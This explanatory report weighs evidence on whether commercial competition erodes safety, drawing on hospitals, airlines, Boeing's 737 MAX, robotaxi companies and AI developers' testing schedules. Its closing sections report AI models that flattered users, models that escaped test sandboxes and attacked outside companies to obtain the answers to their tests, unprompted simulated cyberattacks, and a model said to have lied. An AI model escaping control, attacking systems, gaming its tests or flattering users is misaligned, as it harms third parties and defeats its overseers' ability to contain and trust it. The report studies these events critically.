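Swedish stations also competed in harmless ways. Habte found that stations facing more competition stayed open longer. Drivers want convenient hours and an easy pass, and stations with more rivals gave them more of both.

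English hospitals provide direct evidence on safety. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in closely contested constituencies, so those areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to hospital quality. An additional rival nearby raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and improved survival after emergency heart attacks.

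Prices were largely fixed at both the English hospitals and the New York garages, so both had to compete on quality. The main difference was who suffered when quality was poor. Patients suffer from bad care themselves, and they or their doctors can choose another hospital. Drivers share the harm from a polluting car with everyone else who breathes the air, and passing the test saves them a repair bill.

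### Airline profits and accidents

A company that is short of money may also spend less on safety, whether or not its rivals caused the shortage. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year, controlling for flight length, experience, foreign routes and the general improvement in aviation safety over time.

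An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in different years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the higher profits and the fewer accidents. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample, and she found no clear effect among the largest.

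However, low profits are not the same as strong competition. The United States removed most controls on airline fares and routes in 1978, and Rose found no sign that accident risk increased afterwards. Federal safety rules still applied, which may have limited how far airlines could cut back on safety. Financial pressure might therefore have made some weak airlines less safe without reversing the industry's long-term improvement in safety.

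Later research by Madsen at Brigham Young University, using data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profitability goal was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that less profit means more accidents. They suggest that an airline close to its target may be more tempted to economise on safety than one that has missed it badly.

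### The Boeing 737 MAX

The closest industrial parallel to the Uber crash is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing developed the plane in response to a rival's aircraft and relied on pilots to correct an automated control function if it went wrong. Two of the planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. The following July, American Airlines ordered 260 Airbus planes, and Boeing dropped the idea of an all-new competitor and put new engines on the 737 instead. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down.

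Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only when two kinds of measurement indicated a problem. In 2016, it extended MCAS to lower speeds, let it move the tail surface about four times as far, and removed one of the two conditions, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought it.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS, the plane's automated flight control software, within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic.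 Like Uber, Boeing relied on a person to take over within seconds.

The House report links commercial pressure to particular decisions more directly than any public document does in the Uber case. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if its pilots did need that training. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training requirements. Boeing later asked the US aviation regulator to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the regulator agreed.

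Those documents explain why Boeing played MCAS down, but they are weaker evidence about why it relied on one sensor. Boeing had used two sensors for a version of MCAS on a military tanker, so its engineers knew of a safer arrangement, but the comparison is imperfect because the two systems had different purposes. Airbus was competing with Boeing and did not make the same mistake, but it was ahead and so may have been under less pressure.

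Other official inquiries put less weight on competition. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the design of MCAS, the missing information in the manuals and a wrongly calibrated sensor, but not rivalry with Airbus. A panel of international aviation authorities reported signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing employees who checked the plane on the regulator's behalf. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, while the US Justice Department said senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. The House report, which Democratic staff wrote, blamed the company much more broadly.

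The saving proved very expensive. US authorities grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

The Ford Pinto is a more famous example of a company putting money before safety, but the usual account is unreliable. In 1977, *Mother Jones* reported that Ford had rushed the small car to market to compete with imports, and had calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (Schwartz, 1991) showed that the memo containing this calculation was about fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas the Pinto lawsuits concerned rear-end collisions. Ford had prepared the memo for a federal regulator, using the regulator's own figure for the value of a life, and it covered cars and light trucks across the industry. Schwartz still accepted that Ford had rejected some safer designs partly to save money. The case therefore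 supports the general point that cost can weaken safety, but the memo does not show how Ford designed the Pinto.

### What experts believe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush AI into use to gain an advantage, at an average of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of the 24 risks.

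On average, the experts gave this risk a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and about a 7 percent chance with practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. These thresholds differ greatly in seriousness, so two experts who gave the same percentage may have had very different events in mind.

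Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. The figures also don't measure how much competition lowers safety. A race causes harm indirectly, for example through the early release of a dangerous model. The experts rated dangerous capabilities as a separate risk, so the two estimates may partly count the same events. With precautions, the estimate for racing fell by about 10 percentage points, one of the largest falls for any risk. The experts may have thought racing comparatively easy to restrain, or the estimate may simply have had more room to fall because it started so high.

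## How self-driving companies have behaved since 2018

After the Tempe crash, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo ran driverless taxis in American cities. They competed for the same market but made very different choices about how fast to expand, how much to tell regulators and when to remove human supervisors from their cars. Competition alone therefore cannot explain how any of them behaved, although it seems to have influenced Cruise.

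### What the Tempe crash cost

Uber quickly settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In 2019, prosecutors decided not to charge the company with a crime. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

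The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, but her lawyers disputed this. They said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) gives both sides). If her lawyers were right, Uber's working arrangements contributed more directly to her inattention. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided between the two accounts.

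Uber gave up developing self-driving cars in December 2020, when it sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The unit had been losing money for years, so the crash was not the only reason. NHPR reports that Herzberg's death forced Uber's competitors to slow down.

### Cruise and the October 2023 collision

Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, is the best comparison for Waymo because both ran driverless taxis on the same streets. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) describes San Francisco in 2023 as the only city in the world where two driverless taxi companies competed.

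At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and causing severe injuries.

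The Cruise car had little chance of avoiding the woman once she was in its lane. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the accident for Cruise, found that she landed there 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, while most human drivers need about 1.5 seconds to react to an obvious hazard. But the Nissan had hit her in view of the Cruise car's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car's software had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross its path, but not whether they might hit each other. By a rough estimate based on the speeds Exponent reported, a driver who saw the first impact and braked within two seconds could have stopped in time.

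The dragging was a separate failure. A rule to pull over after a minor collision usually makes sense, because a stopped car blocks traffic and other vehicles may hit it. Cruise's software did not recognise that someone was under the car. Like Uber's limits on braking, the rule had a reasonable purpose but was dangerous when the software classified the situation incorrectly.

Cruise then failed to tell regulators plainly what had happened. According to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and GM, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, and it appeared in notes from one preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue" (Cruise, 2024). Cruise's staff planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings with officials, internet problems probably kept them from seeing the video properly, and nobody from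 Cruise mentioned the dragging.

Cruise sent the full video that day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but its written report left out the dragging. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issued Cruise's driverless permit, did not receive the video for another ten days. It learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended the permit on 24 October.

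Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that Cruise's leaders had fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the company's car for the first impact. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But its lawyers did not interview the regulators and left assessing the safety of Cruise's cars and operations to engineers.

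The finding on intent became harder to accept ten months later, when Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of its agreement with them within three years.

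### Whether Cruise was racing Waymo

The law firm's findings explain why Cruise handled the aftermath badly, but cover little of the commercial pressure before the accident. The main evidence about that pressure comes from people who had attended management meetings and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, was determined to establish the service across the country before Waymo did (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). Some people at Cruise wanted fewer cars in parts of San Francisco to reduce the risk of further incidents, and GM executives questioned whether Cruise's processes were robust enough. According to these sources, Vogt dismissed the concerns.

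One of those GM executives, Craig Glidden, became Cruise's president after the accident. He said in an interview published in The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024) that Cruise had been "really moving fast and other competitors were not". His criticism was not only hindsight, because he had reportedly raised his doubts before the accident, though as the new president he had an obvious reason to criticise his predecessors. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, told Michigan Public (2023) that "everyone knew" Cruise would have the worst accident. Her remark is weaker evidence because she made it after the accident.

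If the insiders were right, the Cruise case shows a more direct link to competition than the Uber case does, because the executive who wanted to beat a named rival also rejected his staff's proposal to run fewer cars as a precaution. Running fewer cars would have made such an accident less likely, but it would not have fixed the software fault. No public evidence suggests that Cruise knew about the fault and left it alone to save time. As at Uber, competition explains the amount of driving better than it explains the software failure.

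### The price of Cruise's mistakes

Cruise's fines were very small for a company of its size. It paid California's utilities regulator $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. It also agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge. NHTSA also required regular reports on its operations and safety. The total of about $2.1 million was less than GM later expected to save per day by giving up robotaxis.

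Losing permission to operate harmed Cruise far more. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city within days of the suspension, then recalled the software in 950 of them. Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut almost a quarter of its workforce.

In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis (GM, 2024). It had spent nearly $10 billion on the company since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It did not mention the accident, which had kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road while Waymo's continued to carry passengers. Cruise probably ended up further behind than if it had expanded more slowly.

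### Tesla's driver-assistance crashes

Tesla sells driver-assistance systems called Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which steer, accelerate and brake but require the driver to keep watching the road. In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he bent down to look for his phone. His car went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman who was standing beside it and severely injuring her boyfriend.

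In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The award was more than 100 times Cruise's total fines.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla has appealed. On 9 November, the company was still arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side says Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

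Business groups have told the court in a brief that awards like the $243 million crash verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation, according to Kang's *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia make a similar argument. They want the court to cancel the award or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

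Tesla usually settles such cases before trial. In September 2026, it settled a claim over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California at about 70 mph while on Autopilot, killing the driver. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the judge in that case had found the name "Autopilot" misleading.

A misleading name makes it harder for customers to choose the safer product, so companies gain less by competing on safety. It is less clear how far Tesla's wish to sell cars influenced its safeguards, partly because settlements keep evidence from coming out at trial.

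### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told investors that the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year. At the end of the year it was still running only in Austin, though Tesla also ran a limited service with human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each Austin car carried a safety monitor, an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. Tesla missed a public deadline but kept its monitors, perhaps out of caution or perhaps because the software could not yet operate without them.

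The early crash figures for Tesla's robotaxis looked poor. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. He compares this with one every 200,000 miles for human drivers, after allowing for unreported crashes.

That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because self-driving companies must report bumps that ordinary drivers would ignore. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reviewed 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that people would probably have reported only 22 percent of the crashes to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. At that rate, only two of Tesla's nine crashes would count, or one every 250,000 miles, about the same as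 human drivers in the IIHS study. However, two crashes are too few for a reliable rate, and Tesla's cars had a person on board to prevent crashes.

Tesla has since run some of its cars without safety monitors. By late 2026, federal records contained 43 crash reports from the service, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The median speed just before these crashes was 1 mph. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million miles driven without monitors between January and mid-October 2026.

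*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* gives Waymo's estimates of 1.98 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in Phoenix and 0.58 for its own cars. At those rates, human drivers would have about six injury crashes in 3.11 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about two. Tesla's record of none over that distance is encouraging, but the distance is too short to show that its cars are as safe as Waymo's. Tesla also keeps its cars to low-speed streets, where injuries are less likely.

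People have caused some of the crashes. In five cases, a remote operator had taken control of a Tesla robotaxi before it hit something, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. In one of these, the operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this method is dangerous or causes only minor damage. Waymo says its remote staff advise the software but do not drive the cars.

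Tesla has also been slow to publish crash details. It kept descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential until 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the first crashes involving remote control, which came to light in the newly released records. Tesla still withholds descriptions of crashes involving its test cars, which, like Uber's, have a human driver at the wheel. Four test versions of its new Cybercab crashed in September 2026, one at 53 mph, and two of the crashes injured someone.

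### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes far more about its safety than its competitors. Its latest figures cover 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

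To calculate these figures, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal government. It uses police crash records and state mileage data to estimate how often human drivers crash, matching for vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo researchers explained the method in a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

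The percentages and differences that Waymo publishes imply roughly these numbers of injury crashes with people outside cars:

| Person involved | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 94 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 44 | 8 |

This reduction is especially relevant to the Uber case, because the people it protects are not Waymo's customers.

The company produced these figures itself, but an independent study broadly supports them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (rates from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 percent,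 almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Other vehicles also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit cars driven by humans. Uber's engineers worried in 2017 that sudden manoeuvres would cause accidents, but Waymo's record suggests that better software can protect pedestrians without causing more rear-end collisions.

The independent study still relied on Waymo for the mileage. No other company supplied its own, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise to compare with Waymo's. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on very few crashes.

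Critics also question the comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and distracted people and often drive old cars. Part of Waymo's advantage may come from modern emergency braking, which people can buy in ordinary new cars. This is a good reason to doubt that Waymo drives better than a careful person in a modern car, but not to doubt the finding that its cars cause less harm than the traffic around them.

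There is much less evidence on deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would normally have only about three in 271 million miles. In one fatal crash in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in the Phoenix area and fell, and another car then hit him and drove away. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

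### Waymo's failures

Waymo's cars have also made serious mistakes. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that the company recalled more than 1,200 of them in 2025 because faulty software had made them hit chains, gates and other barriers. In Austin, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, so Waymo recalled its software again in December 2025. Crash statistics do not reveal a fault like that until a car hits someone, so a low crash rate does not prove that a company has found its most dangerous errors.

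In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, which would have removed almost nine-tenths of the energy of the impact. Uber's car in Tempe had slowed by only about 5 mph before it hit Herzberg.

Waymo has sometimes restricted its service to deal with a risk. In May 2026, it stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities while it improved how its cars handled roadworks. The company gave up some business, at least temporarily, to correct a problem that, according to federal records, had not yet caused a crash in Phoenix.

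### Whether safety has paid

Waymo has grown quickly. By September 2026, it had about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities and was providing over 500,000 paid rides a week. Its cars drove about 50 million driverless miles between April and June, as many as in the whole period IIHS had studied.

This growth fits the view that safety can pay, but it doesn't show that passengers chose Waymo for its safety record. They may care more about the price, the wait or the novelty. Tesla's service shows how much convenience matters. A Reuters reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a five-mile trip in one of its cars, according to Engadget. The number of rides also doesn't show whether Waymo makes a profit, because it could be losing money on each one.

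Waymo's success may also be the cause of its caution rather than the result. The company began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded and well before Uber started work on self-driving cars, and it has had a very rich parent company to pay for slow development. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be careful because its rivals are far behind. Waymo fits that description, while Uber and Cruise were trying to catch up.

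Operating permits link safety to business more clearly. The California regulator suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the collision, while Waymo kept its own. This removed Cruise from the market, so passengers did not need to compare the two companies' crash rates. But the suspension was partly a punishment for concealment, so it gave companies a reason to be honest about accidents as well as to avoid them.

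Waymo has a good safety record, but Infobae reports that officials in some of the largest American cities are still reluctant to let it operate because they worry about disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs. Further safety improvements would not address either concern, so they may bring Waymo little new business in those cities.

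## Testing time and release dates at AI developers

California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road by suspending a permit, but frontier developers in the United States need no permit to release a new AI model. They decide for themselves how much testing is enough. Staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have repeatedly told journalists that tests were cut short to meet release dates. There is less public evidence about other developers, and most of it concerns safety reports published late.

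### From a finished model to a release

A newly trained model can already write code and use software, but its developer does not yet know exactly what it can do or how it will behave. Most large developers then take roughly these steps, often several at once.

| Step | What happens | How a deadline can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Staff measure what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as hacking | They run fewer tests, or test an earlier version |
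| Red-teaming | People try to provoke harmful behaviour | Testers have time only for familiar tricks |
| Outside evaluation | Independent researchers or a government institute run their own tests | They get access late, or for a few days |
| Safeguards | The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters and monitoring, and tests again | It skips the second round of tests |
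| Published report | The developer describes the tests and their results in a "system card" or "model card" | The report appears after the release |

Developers often have to test a model's capabilities without safeguards, because a test shows little about how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. According to Gold's *What went wrong* (2026), companies often remove a model's safeguards for testing and confine it to a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be cut off from the rest of the world. The sandbox then becomes the main safety layer.

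A deadline matters less for tests that computers can run by themselves. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000. A test of 500 tasks has a 61 percent chance of missing the fault, while a test of 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. With enough computers, the larger test can finish just as quickly. But somebody has to think of the test first. A person who tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

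Outside evaluators can also find problems that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that on one of OpenAI's internal tests of how models use a computer, the share of "misaligned" outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with an earlier model to 3.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra. But AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra launched unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two earlier models. The two tests measured different things, so both results may be right. The institute published its study on 28 September, when the model was already on the market.

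The decision to release a model is a matter of judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that it regularly makes such judgements and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is growth of 47 percent, down from 144 percent in the second quarter.

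Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* says about half of this falls before December 2030. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* says about $70 billion falls within twelve months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Many of the contracts cannot be cancelled, so the company must pay even if its sales disappoint.

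Anthropic could still afford to release a model a month late. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), raising about $79 billion before fees. The pressure comes from having to keep growing for years, and much of that growth depends on new models. More than 80 percent of revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many large customers have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so they can leave when a rival releases something better.

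The 80 percent figure doesn't measure the cost of a delay, because many customers would keep using the old model while they waited. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing capacity than it could supply. A company that already turns business away loses less by delaying a release than one with spare capacity.

AI developers have more to lose by delaying a release when cheaper rivals are close behind. Some of these rivals offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that such models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a leading developer that spends an extra month on testing gives up about a quarter of its lead. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the developer platform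 Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 percent in April, although Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September.

OpenAI is under similar pressure. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes both companies as facing rising computing costs while they compete for business customers. OpenAI has filed to go public and is considering a listing in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

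*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) argues that both companies need to keep offering better models to justify such high valuations. Anthropic's new shareholders have little direct power to demand this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, says that the company must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit and that the founders and a trust keep control. But a company that needs outside money for its computers still has reason to care what investors think.

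Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't use them. New models may also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list even unlikely risks in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passages show that Anthropic recognises the pressure, but not that it has given in to it.

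### Shortened tests and late reports, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post, citing anonymous insiders, reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned the week of the launch and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* treats his departure as part of a longer pattern.

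The launch date later became an issue in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had brought the launch forward to beat Google and had cut months of planned safety tests to one week. Other families have since made similar claims. OpenAI denied that it had caused Raine's death and said he had misused the product.

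The schedule may not explain the harm, even if the families are right about it. The tests the Post described checked for dangers such as help with weapons, but Raine's parents complain about how the chatbot behaved over months of intimate conversation. A longer round of the same tests would probably have missed this behavior, so more time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test long conversations with vulnerable people.

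In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the tests, who also said the work had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the new schedule "reckless". OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

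This is some of the better evidence that competition reduces testing, because it compares the same company at two times. OpenAI had no close competitor when it was testing GPT-4 in late 2022. By 2025 it was competing with Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Automation could explain part of the change, but not the testers' complaint that they had too little time.

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, users in a small trial had liked the new version, and the company had no test for flattery that could block a release. OpenAI released the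 update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI blamed its measurements rather than a deadline. One cause it named was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, just as passengers like a car that seldom brakes, so a company can weaken safety by pleasing its customers even when it has plenty of time.

At Google and xAI, the dispute was about when the companies published their safety reports. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report and published one in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who co-wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, said the company had tested for dangerous abilities before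 the launch. Nobody outside a company can check its testing until the report appears, though a late report does not prove that the tests were late or missing.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to issue a report with each new frontier model, which has made it harder to publish these reports late. Releases have not slowed. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in September 2026 and was preparing another model for October.

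### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI models did damage while their developers were still testing them. Until that year, people had mostly worried that hurried testing would let a dangerous model reach the public.

On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards off. About 1,200 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way to communicate with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack to get the answers to their test, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

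According to Hindustan Times, some researchers at Anthropic first took this as proof that their own methods were safer. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies too. Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. Google and Meta later reported similar escapes.

The best evidence that haste played a part comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack, two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new protections. A spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously but recognises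 "a need to move faster" on security, and that it has slowed some of its AI development.

No public document in the Uber case is as direct as this. Robbie Miller also warned Uber's executives before the accident, but his warning did not mention deadlines, and no reply has become public. At OpenAI, employees warned about the kind of safeguard that later proved too weak, and executives gave the schedule as their reason for going ahead. The New York Times saw the employees' messages, but its article is less clear about whether reporters also saw the executives' answer. The article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

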